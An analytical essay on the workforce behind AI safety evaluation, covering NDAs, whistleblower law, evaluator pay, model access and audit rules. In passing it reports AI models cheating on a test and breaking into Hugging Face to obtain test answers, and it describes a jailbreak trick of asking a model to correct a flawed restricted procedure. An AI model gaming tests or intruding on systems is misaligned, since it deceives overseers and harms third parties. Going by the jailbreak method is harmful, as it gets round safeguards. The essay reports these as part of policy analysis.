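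The dispute is mainly over which vendor wins a developer's orders. Even if Scale is right about Ling, its complaint gives it no claim on a biologist who writes problems for both companies. The biologist's knowledge of cell cultures is not Scale's secret, although grading guides she wrote for one of Scale's clients might be.

Courts have also been reluctant to treat hiring as theft. In June 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, dismissed for the second time xAI's suit accusing OpenAI of poaching xAI staff and encouraging them to steal source code. She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, and she did not let xAI amend its complaint again (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026).

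The same reasoning should help evaluators that hire from developers. An evaluator could ask a new employee how she tested models at her old job, but its legal position would be much weaker if it asked her to bring the tests. A nondisclosure agreement might still forbid her to describe her methods. Even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend against, which should be a bigger problem for a nonprofit with a few dozen staff than for OpenAI.

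### Whether buyers need exclusivity

Buyers can argue that they need exclusivity to recover what they spent on data. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) points out that data is nonrival, meaning that one company's use of it leaves just as much for others. A developer that pays for a new dataset may therefore see its rivals benefit from it for a fraction of the cost. Invisible Technologies, which sells exclusive environments, tells developers that an environment any competitor can license is "a training input, not an advantage."

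The prices of exclusive contracts suggest that the buyer is mostly paying to keep the data from its rivals, rather than helping to cover the cost of making it. About five companies account for most spending on training data, and an exclusive environment sells for four to five times the ordinary price. A vendor would therefore earn about as much by selling the same environment to all five at the ordinary price as by selling it exclusively to one, and could recover its costs either way. This comparison rests on two founders' estimates, and a vendor with very unusual data might not find five buyers.

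The argument from cost is stronger when a buyer pays for a dataset before it exists. Epoch approached several possible funders for FrontierMath before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. A commenter on the LessWrong post used Epoch's job adverts to estimate that the test cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Without OpenAI, FrontierMath might have been smaller or might not have been made at all. But a sponsor can pay for a test without owning it, as Schmidt Sciences has done with Open Problems. Large developers could also share the cost of a test that all of them would use, since $2 million is a small sum for them.

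Buyers can also argue that exclusivity keeps tests from leaking. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that data can become rival through contamination. One careless user can spoil a test for everyone, and every extra copy adds to the risk. That risk justifies limiting the number of copies, but it is a poor reason to give the only outside copy to a developer. If preventing leaks were the only aim, no developer would hold the test, because developers want high scores and have the means to train on the answers.

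Some tests need much less secrecy. No one knew the solutions to the problems in Epoch's Open Problems when Epoch chose them, so a model whose answer passes the checking program has found some new mathematics, provided that the program works. This is true however the model was trained, even if a developer used the checking program to reward it for accepted answers. Epoch has removed two problems because their programs were not reliable enough.

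Epoch AI goes further with FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems that were all unsolved as of August 2026. Epoch expects people to publish and discuss solutions, which will eventually enter training data. It can then drop the problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all the models on the rest. The weakness is that the test shrinks as people and AI systems solve more problems.

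Keller's questions don't fit this approach because she has to know the answer before she can write the grading guide. The guide has to stay private, and the developer whose model it will test is the least suitable owner.

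## Nondisclosure agreements that bind individual experts

Even when no developer has bought exclusive rights to Keller's work, she has usually signed a nondisclosure agreement that bars her from talking about it. The agreement binds her personally and can remain in force long after she stops working for the vendor.

At Mercor, Keller would sign an offer letter, a worker agreement, and a separate agreement on confidential information and the ownership of inventions. Mercor lets contractors read the last two before signing, but it uses the same text for everyone and won't change it on request, so she can only accept the terms or turn down the work.

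A developer can influence these terms without dealing with Keller directly. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) require subcontractors to apply OpenAI's safeguards to all personnel who handle its confidential data. A data vendor bound by these measures would have to pass them on to Keller, perhaps without telling her where they came from.

### What the clauses cover

The most important clause is the definition of confidential information, because the others depend on it. At Mercor, project materials, client information and prompts are confidential, which covers harmless questions and routine instructions as well as anything hazardous Keller sees. She may still describe the work in general terms. Mercor gives contractors a sample sentence about writing coding problems that language models could not solve, and she could put a biology version on her CV.

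She could also name Mercor there, but Mercor's *Social Media and Internet Use Policies* forbid contractors from naming its clients or mentioning client-specific work. The policies mainly concern contractors' online posts, but they apply whenever a contractor refers to Mercor, its clients or the work. A cautious person would therefore assume they also cover a form she sends to an evaluator.

An expert's confidentiality obligations may have no end date. OpenAI (2023) invited outside experts to join its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of model testers, and warned them that projects were often subject to nondisclosure agreements or would stay confidential "for an indefinite period". Members might work as little as five hours a year, so a few hours of testing could bind an expert for life. OpenAI closed applications in December 2023 and still listed them as closed in June 2026.

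The ownership clause transfers Keller's rights in what she writes. Mercor also bars contractors from reusing work they produced for it or its clients, so she can't sell the same cell-culture problem to SecureBio. She can presumably write a new problem about cell cultures, but if it resembles the old one, she may have to show that she didn't copy it.

Vendors can enforce these promises in several ways. An undated version of Mercor's *Terms of service*, which newer agreements may have replaced, warns of legal action against contractors who bypass Mercor. Unless Mercor consents, contractors may not work, even unpaid, for any organisation it introduced them to until two years after their engagement ends. The *Annotator Master Services Agreement* of Claru, a smaller vendor, gives the company access to a contractor's business records until a year after her last project, so that it can check she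 has kept its secrets. If Keller's records also held an evaluator's private test questions, she might have to break one agreement to comply with the other.

Lawsuits against individual annotators are probably rare, since most have little money and the publicity would be bad. But Keller has a reason to stay quiet even if she doesn't expect a lawsuit, because a vendor can stop offering her work.

### Publishing findings and testing rival models

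Suppose Keller spends a week testing an unreleased model for a developer and finds that it gives expert advice on a laboratory step that most students fail. The developer may publish the finding. OpenAI says it has published many of its red-teamers' results in system cards, the reports that accompany its models. It also says that joining its red-teaming network does not restrict members from publishing their own research. Keller can therefore keep writing about viruses, but under her nondisclosure agreement she can't publish what she saw the model do or publicly correct a system card that understates her finding.

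The agreement can also make her worse at testing other models. Suppose she discovers that the developer's model refuses to write out a restricted procedure but will correct a flawed version that the user supplies. A month later, an evaluator asks her to test a rival's model. She has to decide whether the trick is part of her general skill as a red-teamer or confidential information from the first developer. She could safely use it again if she had used it for years, but a lawyer might tell her not to if she worked it out while studying the first model's refusals.

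If she leaves it alone, the rival's model may pass a test it should have failed. She can't explain the gap without giving away the secret, so the evaluator won't know that she skipped anything. Keller could reduce the risk by giving the evaluator a list of standard attacks from published research and letting a colleague choose which to run. But the list would not cover unpublished attacks, which are the reason to hire an expert.

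### A conflict form that Keller cannot complete

Before an audit, an evaluator needs to know whether its experts have ties to the developer under audit. Imagine that it sends Keller a short form:

1. List every organisation that has paid you for AI-related work in the past three years.
2. State whether you have worked on a project for the developer under audit, directly or through another company.
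3. State whether any agreement limits your answers.

When the evaluator asks her to list who has paid her, she can truthfully answer "Mercor", but that doesn't tell them which developer received her work.

If Mercor never named the client, she can only answer the question about the developer by writing that she doesn't know. If the project instructions revealed the client, "yes" might breach her contract and "no" would be a lie. She could write "I can't say", but that keeps the secret only if she gives the same answer about every developer, which makes her answers useless. If she tells one evaluator that she has never worked for Google and another that she can't say whether she has worked for OpenAI, anyone who compares the forms can guess that the client was OpenAI.

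The question about agreements is easier to answer. She can disclose that she signed a confidentiality agreement with Mercor, which at least alerts the evaluator to the gap. She can also show how large the gap might be by sharing the engagement letter that Mercor issues to contractors, which confirms that they took part in a project and gives the dates, pay rate and expected hours. The hours matter because an evaluator might reasonably ignore ten hours of grading for an unknown client but not a thousand.

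Without the client's name, the evaluator has to guess whether Keller has worked on the models it is auditing. Suppose a vendor divides its projects equally among five developers and Keller has worked on three projects assigned at random. The chance that at least one was for the developer under audit is 1 − (4/5)³, or about 49%. If 100 virologists had the same history, rejecting them all would exclude about 51 people with no tie to the developer, while accepting them all would bring in about 49 who had helped train its models, some without knowing it.

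The developer under audit could solve much of this problem, because the evaluator most needs to know who has worked for that developer. The developer could authorise its vendors to tell the evaluator, in confidence, whether anyone on the proposed team had worked on its projects. The vendors could check their payment records, and Keller wouldn't need to learn who the client was.

This would let the vendors find out who was about to audit one of their biggest customers. Where one vendor had recruited through another, both would have to search their records. This approach would also do nothing about Keller's ties to the developer's rivals, because those rivals have no reason to help.

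Developers can have the same problem with their own testers. OpenAI listed "No conflicts of interest" among its criteria for the Red Teaming Network. An applicant who had spent the previous year writing problems for an unnamed rival could not have told OpenAI whether she met that criterion.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees of developers sign nondisclosure agreements too, and they can have far more to lose than a contractor. In 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement to keep their equity. According to Futurism, which quoted her report, the agreement contained nondisclosure and non-disparagement clauses. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, and may forbid even criticism based entirely on public information. OpenAI dropped the practice soon after the report.

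Equity gives such a clause its force. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported data that put the median pay of an engineer at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. That is $245,000 to $317,000 in equity for a single year, and someone who has stayed for several years could have much more at stake. If an evaluator hired a person bound by such a clause, that person could lose this equity by signing a critical report.

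The dispute also influenced the case for legislation. When senators introduced a federal whistleblower bill in 2025, the office of Senator Chris Coons said that AI companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements had a "chilling effect" on current and former employees who wanted to report problems to the government.

### Legal exceptions and who gets them

Some laws let people report wrongdoing whatever they have signed. Contractors like Keller get less from these laws than employees do:

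| Rule | Does it help Keller, who works through a vendor? | Whom it lets people tell |
|---|---|---|
| US trade-secret immunity | Yes, if she suspects that someone has broken the law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence |
| California's SB 53 | No, it protects only employees | The state attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, if EU law governs her working relationship | Internal channels and public authorities, or the public in limited cases |
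| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes against the vendor, but less clearly against the developer | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and some people at her employer |

The trade-secret immunity is the most widely available of these in the United States. Under the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions*, nobody is liable under trade-secret law for confidentially disclosing a secret to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees, a term that includes contractors and consultants, according to PolicyRisk's plain-language summary, *Title 18, §1833*.

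But the immunity is narrow. It refers to liability under trade-secret law, so a vendor might still sue Keller for breach of contract. It also may not cover warnings about a model that is dangerous if no one has broken a law.

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, bars developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a serious danger, even if the developer has broken no law. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must arise from a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

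Early drafts would also have protected contractors, but the final amendment removed that protection, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. This matters because developers often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, as Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out. The institute suggests that contractors who work full time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court to treat them as employees, but Keller, who grades answers in the evenings for a vendor, would have little chance.

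The European Union gives Keller much more protection. Its Whistleblower Directive covers self-employed people and subcontractors, and it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2, 2026. If she reasonably believes she must disclose something to reveal a breach, and reports it as the directive requires, she does not break her nondisclosure agreement. No contract can waive this right. The directive also covers breaches at an organisation she has dealt with through her work, which should include a developer she deals with through a vendor.

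Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the directive, explain that it protects someone based in the EU even if her contract is not European. By that reading, Keller would be protected if she worked for Mercor from Lyon, but not if she did the same work from Boston on an American contract. Member states have also implemented the directive unevenly. She can go public only in limited cases, such as when the authorities failed to act in time or she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. People with professional ties to a developer can also report anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which may help a nervous contractor more than the right to sue afterwards.

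The U.S. *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former contractors, and no contract could waive its protections. It was still a bill in July 2026 and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the next Congress begins in January 2027.

The bill only partly covers people in Keller's position, because it defines an employer as someone who pays a worker for work, which in her case is the vendor. If the vendor dropped her for reporting the developer to a regulator, she would have a claim against the vendor. But if she instead reported her concern to the developer's own safety team, the bill might not protect her, since it covers internal reports only to people at her employer. Gitau and colleagues find a similar gap for staff at independent evaluators, who test a developer's models without being its employees or contractors. They want the bill to protect anyone who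 has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

Gitau and colleagues also argue that making a nondisclosure agreement unenforceable after someone has reported isn't enough. Many people will never report, because they believe the agreement is valid or can't afford to find out. The US Securities and Exchange Commission addressed this problem in finance by forbidding companies to impede reports to it, including through confidentiality agreements. A similar rule for AI would make clauses that deter reporting illegal.

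None of these laws solves the problem with the conflict form, because they protect people who report a danger or a violation, and grading answers for a developer is usually neither. Even if Keller had a legal right to tell the attorney general that a model might help someone start an epidemic, she could still have no right to tell an auditor which developer paid for her work last spring.

### Which clauses the case for secrecy justifies

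Some of what Keller sees should stay secret. If she gets a model to explain how to fix a step that usually stops people from growing a dangerous virus, publishing the exchange would give everyone the fix. California's legislators exempted whistleblowers' reports under SB 53 from the state's public records law for similar reasons, finding that the reports might contain information that "could threaten public safety" or compromise the response to an incident.

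A working method for getting past a model's safeguards is most dangerous before the developer has fixed the flaw. Private test questions, like those in FrontierMath, lose much of their value once models can train on them. Developers also have an ordinary business interest in hiding their weaknesses from rivals.

These are good reasons to restrict what Keller publishes about the content of her work, and they may even justify a broad restriction. A virologist can't always tell which harmless-looking detail an attacker is missing, so letting her decide what to publish is riskier than restricting everything. But having someone check her draft by a fixed deadline could also protect the hazardous details, without keeping the rest secret forever.

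An indefinite duty of confidentiality makes sense for dangerous biology, which may be as dangerous in twenty years as it is now, but it makes less sense for the other secrets. An expert can usually disclose a flaw some time after the developer fixes it, with the delay allowing for the chance that other companies' models have the same flaw. Test questions can become public once nobody uses the test, and a developer's training priorities are probably out of date within a year or two. One agreement could set a different period for each kind of secret.

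Claiming ownership of the questions is also reasonable, because a buyer of private material needs to know that the author won't resell it. That doesn't require claiming Keller's general knowledge of virology or red-teaming. Mercor's two-year ban on working directly for its clients seems to protect its business as an intermediary more than it protects anyone's secrets.

The case for secrecy does not justify a non-disparagement clause, because Keller can say that a developer's safety work is poor without revealing any laboratory details. It also does not justify preventing reports to officials, who can receive hazardous information in confidence.

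Whether contractors should be free to disclose the client's name is harder to decide. A developer may fear that rivals will draw conclusions if fifty virologists announce that they have been working for it. But rivals would learn nothing from contractors telling an evaluator that kept the name confidential and used it only to decide who could join an audit. Vendors could allow this by adding one sentence to their standard agreements, though it would help only contractors who know who the client was.

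## Why public and nonprofit evaluators lose recruits

A specialist whose contracts leave her free to work for an evaluator may still take a developer's job instead.

### Salaries and shares

Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* builds autonomous AI systems, tests them and develops defences against them. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* designs safeguards and then attacks them. OpenAI has also advertised a job in misalignment research, which is closer to METR's subject. METR advertised for a *Member of Technical Staff* in March 2026, mainly to find people to run its tests on new models. Britain's AI Security Institute advertised for a *Research Scientist CAST Propensity* in late 2025 to study unintended model behaviour.

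| Employer and post | Annual salary | Shares as well? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, autonomous systems | $320,000–850,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity risks | $380,000–500,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI, misalignment | $295,000–445,000 | Yes |
| METR, technical staff | $285,548–503,116 | No |
| AI Security Institute, research scientist | £65,000–145,000 (about $85,000–190,000) | No |

The dollar figures for the British post assume an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound.

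On salary alone, METR competes well. The top of its range is slightly above the top of both OpenAI ranges, and METR describes its base salaries on its *Careers* page as "competitive with top AI labs". That is fair except at the senior end, where Anthropic's range goes far higher. METR has raised its pay a lot to get this close. An old notice for research scientists offered $158,000 to $365,000. Another offered $250,000 to $450,000, and in it METR said it was open to paying much more for exceptional researchers. By comparison, OpenAI offered $555,000 plus equity in December 2025 for a head of preparedness, who would lead the testing of its models for dangerous abilities, according to *OpenAI Is Prepared to Pay Someone $555,000* (Shibu, 2025).

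Equity contributes more to the pay gap than salary does. Gitau and colleagues cite figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at $557,000 a year, of which $240,000 to $312,000 is not equity. METR could match the non-equity part with a salary near the bottom of its range, but would have to exceed the top of its range to match the whole package. This comparison probably understates the gap for the people METR most wants, because the salary for Anthropic's red-team job starts at $320,000 before equity.

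Anthropic has also recently gone public (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, so a cautious recruit might have valued them at less. Listed shares have a daily market price, and staff can usually sell them once any initial restrictions end. The listing could therefore make Anthropic's offers more attractive to new recruits while making it easier for older employees to leave. Someone who has already sold a few million dollars of stock can afford to take a job that offers none, and no longer has a conflict of interest from owning those shares.

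The British government is much further behind on pay. The top of the institute's range is nearly $100,000 below the bottom of METR's. Comparing the institute's pay with Anthropic's is a little unfair, because Anthropic's red-team job requires moving to San Francisco and many people in London wouldn't go. But those willing to move could earn several times as much.

The UK AI Security Institute can pay as much as it does only by splitting its salaries into base pay and an allowance. *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a 2025 job notice, offered £65,000 to £75,000 at the most junior level, of which only £35,720 was base salary. The rest, between 45% and 52% of the total, was a "technical talent allowance". The institute tells applicants that these are civil service terms, and that the allowance comes in the same paycheck and can be spent on anything. Adding the allowance was probably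 easier than changing the civil service's pay grades. Without it, the institute would be offering some machine learning researchers only the base salary, about $46,000 a year.

### METR's search for researchers

METR's trouble hiring suggests that salary is not the main obstacle, since METR should otherwise find it far easier to hire than the UK institute does. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that people were its main constraint. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, Barnes wanted METR, which had 35 staff, to be many times larger and said it could raise the money it needed. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limited how many questions METR could study, especially about how models reason internally, and that he would be very happy if the whole field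 had ten times as many people.

It is strange for an employer to say that money isn't the problem when it offers up to $503,116 and still can't fill its posts, because an economist would suggest offering more. Barnes also had a reason to stress the shortage, since an interview about it also advertises the jobs.

In its March notice, METR asked for people who know what successful and unsuccessful work looks like in frontier machine learning research, and who can lead a large project from the first idea to a reliable system. Few places outside the developers offer that experience. In its older notice, METR listed work at a frontier lab as a bonus. The ideal candidate therefore often already has a developer's salary and shares, and would give up any unvested shares by leaving.

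METR could try to outbid the developers. Paying all 25 of its technical staff $850,000, the top of Anthropic's salary range, would cost at least $8.7 million a year more than paying them all the top of METR's own range. Some donors could afford that. Higher pay would help METR, but many of the extra recruits would probably come from other evaluators, government institutes or academic safety research, so the field would gain fewer people than METR did. Parikh wants a field ten times the size, which would require more trained people, and higher salaries increase their number only slowly.

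The shortage may have affected what METR works on. In March, METR listed four main research streams and marked the one that measures models' abilities as "currently paused". It may have lacked the staff or moved them to something more urgent. METR did publish new measurements of those abilities in November.

AI might eventually relieve the shortage, but models are much better at writing code than at tasks that depend on judgment. As part of the November work, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's March notice was mostly for people who build and run tests, so AI may soon do more of that work while leaving METR just as short of people who can think of a good test.

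### What the job offers besides pay

Evaluation scientists want to study the most capable models, and developers have them first. Outside testers often share one connection to an unreleased model, with a cap on how much they can use it, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some told Axios they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks. The tests have also become expensive because harder ones take more computing power. METR has to ask developers for use of their models, but it gets that use for free, which helps with the cost.

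Researchers at AI developers can have much more interesting work than those at outside evaluators. Anthropic offers recruits the chance to train AI agents, set them against each other in simulated attacks, and connect its models to robots. It also promises that their work will inform decisions by the company's leaders. Someone who cares mainly about safety might reasonably conclude that she could do more good there than at an outside evaluator waiting for access to models.

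The UK's AI Security Institute competes on influence instead. *Misuse Red Team*, a job notice that closed in September 2026, described the institute as the "largest and best-funded team" working to understand advanced AI risks, with direct lines to the prime minister's office. For a researcher who wants governments to act on her results, that access may be worth a large pay cut. METR's president, Chris Painter, makes a similar appeal when he calls METR "humanity's preparedness team", borrowing the name of the teams that handle these risks inside developers.

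Some jobs at the UK AI Security Institute require security clearance, which is official permission to handle secret material, and this shrinks its pool of recruits further. The institute says the lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest, Developed Vetting, at least ten. For its chemical and biological team, the institute wanted only people who could meet the criteria for Developed Vetting, according to *Research Scientist*, and this largely restricts the job to UK nationals.

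That rules out Keller unless she is British. A developer has no such rule for most of its jobs, and a data vendor can hire her almost wherever she lives. Some restriction is hard to avoid, because the team may have to work with secret intelligence about weapons. But the government loses most of the world's virologists in the field where it has the fewest experts to choose from. It could recover a few by giving uncleared experts the testing work that involves nothing secret, such as grading ordinary laboratory questions.

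Visa rules help METR recruit. The H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, has an annual quota, and companies usually have to enter a lottery for a place. METR (2026) says it can likely sponsor the quota-exempt version available to nonprofit research organisations. Anthropic also sponsors visas and keeps an immigration lawyer, but warns that it can't secure a visa for every role and candidate. The exemption may also help METR keep staff, because someone who arrives on an exempt visa normally needs a place under the quota before moving to a company.

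Evaluators can also lose recruits because of when and how they hire. The UK AI Security Institute at one point listed no open technical roles. A researcher leaving a developer then would have had to wait for an opening, and then for any vetting. METR's hiring process can also take time. It may ask for a coding test, work to do at home, several interviews and a trial of about two days in its office, though it pays candidates for the tests and the trial where their visas allow it. A small organisation has good reason to be careful, since one bad hire is a larger share of its staff.

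Job security probably explains less. OpenAI employs its researchers at will, so it can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. METR depends on donations, which can stop, and a new government can change an institute's budget or purpose. In any case, an evaluation scientist with the right experience could find another job quickly. The risk is greater for Keller, who has a university post to lose.

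### Moves between developers and checkers

The best-known move is Barnes's own. According to METR's *Beth Barnes* page, she worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting AI progress, and then at OpenAI, where she tested coding models for misalignment before their release. She later did similar work at METR, outside the AI companies. She told Business Insider that her time at OpenAI convinced her the field needed an organisation that could judge AI's progress without a company's commercial goals.

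The UK's AI Security Institute has also recruited from developers, and says in one notice to applicants that its technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. The pay gap evidently doesn't stop everyone. People who have already earned a lot from shares may find it easier to accept, in which case the institute would get more senior researchers from developers than junior ones.

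Moves in the other direction are harder to track. METR has lost at least one experienced researcher, Lawrence Chan, whom Axios interviewed about the difficulties of testing. But evaluators have reason to publicize hires from developers and not departures, so public lists of names are a poor guide to which side is gaining more people. Barnes complained about people METR could not hire and did not describe a wave of resignations.

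An evaluator that hires from a developer gains someone who knows which internal records exist and which questions will embarrass the company. But the evaluator's own staff can also leave for a developer, taking with them knowledge of how outsiders will test its models. They may still make those models safer, but the evaluator loses a colleague and its tests become easier to anticipate. Financial auditors have cooling-off rules that delay such moves, while an AI evaluator may have none.

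Closer cooperation with developers could cause evaluators to lose more staff. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* describes a new kind of job, in which METR's researchers work inside AI companies to investigate incidents and test how well the companies monitor their own AI agents. Researchers who do this well will demonstrate their skills every day to a company that can offer them shares.

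### Bidding for software flaws

Evaluators sometimes need specific knowledge more than they need a recruit, and they can be outbid for that too. EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws that could not have been in their training data.

Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, told Axios that to build the test responsibly his company would have to buy such flaws, known as zero-days, on the market where hackers sell them. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Canal said he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments, which push up the price.

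At those prices, a test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. The top salary in METR's range would buy about five to ten flaws. Flaws also become less useful for testing over time. If an evaluator reports a flaw so that the software's maker can fix it, descriptions of it will soon appear online, and the next model may learn them. If the evaluator keeps the flaw secret to protect the test, everyone who uses the software stays exposed. A spy agency that buys a flaw to use it doesn't face this choice, and it can pay according to what the flaw is worth as a weapon.

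One developer dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet by itself. This would be cheaper, but the evaluator would depend on a developer's model to write the test for developers' models. The model would also be searching for weaknesses in real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a test.

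Large developers could easily pay for zero-days, and so could governments that already buy them for other purposes. A government institute might be able to borrow zero-days from its own country's security agencies, if those agencies trusted it enough. An independent evaluator would have to raise the money or not build the test.

### Whether people or access is the tighter limit

METR used to think that developers' willingness to share access and information limited its work more than its own capacity or expertise did, though it admitted that it could not promise every leading developer a thorough evaluation at short notice. Some useful checks take little of an evaluator's time, such as commenting on a draft safety policy, going through a list of good testing practices, or placing one employee inside a developer to watch how it works. A shortage of evaluators is a poor reason for a developer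 to refuse these checks.

Chan still sees access as the main problem. Developers choose whether to let outsiders test their private models, he told Axios, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". He thinks the short testing periods, limited connections and expensive tests are all "downstream of this problem". On this view, hiring another hundred evaluators would mostly mean more people waiting for the same limited access.

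METR's access has improved a great deal since it took that view. In October 2025 it published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and in March 2026 it reviewed the equivalent report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, found that the model cheated repeatedly, and gave OpenAI its findings before the launch, according to 金融界. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it would ask METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to help investigate.

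In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators who would work inside the company, and named METR as an example. In October it was announced that six METR staff would get such access, Irwin reports.

Six people are about a sixth of METR's staff. METR has worked with five developers to assess risks from their models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If each developer needed a team of six, METR would need 30 people, but it has 25 technical staff apart from its leaders. Nobody would be left to design new tests or examine other companies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff to be a meaningful check even on Anthropic. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it gives METR, and more staff would not fix that.

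Whether an evaluator is limited more by staff or by access depends on the evaluator and the kind of check. Staff are now probably the tighter limit for METR, because developers have begun to offer it work that takes a whole team months. Access is still the tighter limit for testers who share a capped connection for a few days. More of the work may also come to take months. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that a badly misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, long before its release. Checking for that would require deeper access than most outsiders have, and staff who stay throughout training.

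Researchers once had to join a developer to study its newest models, but they can now do some of that work at METR, so better access to the models should help METR recruit. Painter expects clear regulation to help too. He told Business Insider that more employees of AI companies might join METR, even without shares, if there were a settled system of oversight, and that the field could then grow very quickly.

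His forecast is untested, but it could come true even if only a small fraction of those employees moved. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter warning that AI might be advancing faster than humans can control it. If one in a hundred of the signatories moved to METR, its technical staff would grow by half.

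## New audit duties and the people they require

New audit rules could add to evaluators' work long before many of those employees move. In 2024 and 2025, American bills that would have required outside audits of AI developers either failed or lost the requirement. Irwin recounts that New York's RAISE Act lost its audit clause before the governor signed it. In 2026 Illinois passed an audit law, six companies promised the White House they would hire auditors, and legislators in Massachusetts and Congress proposed stricter rules.

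| Measure | Companies covered | Outside check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX | An auditor, hired by December 31, 2026 | Voluntary promise |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue the year before | Yearly compliance audit from January 1, 2028 | Law |
| Massachusetts' Mass Wins Act | AI companies | Yearly compliance audit, plus a risk evaluation about every four months | In conference in mid-November |
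| Federal FRONTIER Act, lower tier | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Yearly compliance audit | Bill in a House committee |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, upper tier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The same audit, plus an assessment by a licensed verifier | Bill in a House committee |
| Jacobs–Beyer bill | Not yet known | Independent verifiers, with the government doing some of the work at first | No text as of mid-November |

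### How the texts define an auditor

The White House accord has the earliest deadline and the loosest terms. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document with four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a board committee hears from all of them. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

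The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting on December 3. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they will hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They may therefore hire auditors a month before there are standards to check. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a firm that has not yet found the staff.

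The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules on who may do them would probably bring her customers. Wheeler (2026), who has nothing to sell, makes a similar complaint in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objecting that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

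In Illinois, a developer must retain "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" each year, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The audit covers the part of the law on frameworks, the published plans in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. The auditor must report whether the developer complied and make recommendations. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

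The Massachusetts bill would go further. Irwin reports that it would give outside verifiers advance access to models and the power to question companies. Ben Snyder of Encode, an advocacy group, told Irwin that the bill is "stronger than any AI safety regulation on the books today." Negotiators from the two chambers of the state legislature were still working on it in mid-November.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed definitions. For the yearly compliance audit, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, although the developer may pay the auditor. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably meet that test by hiring subcontractors.

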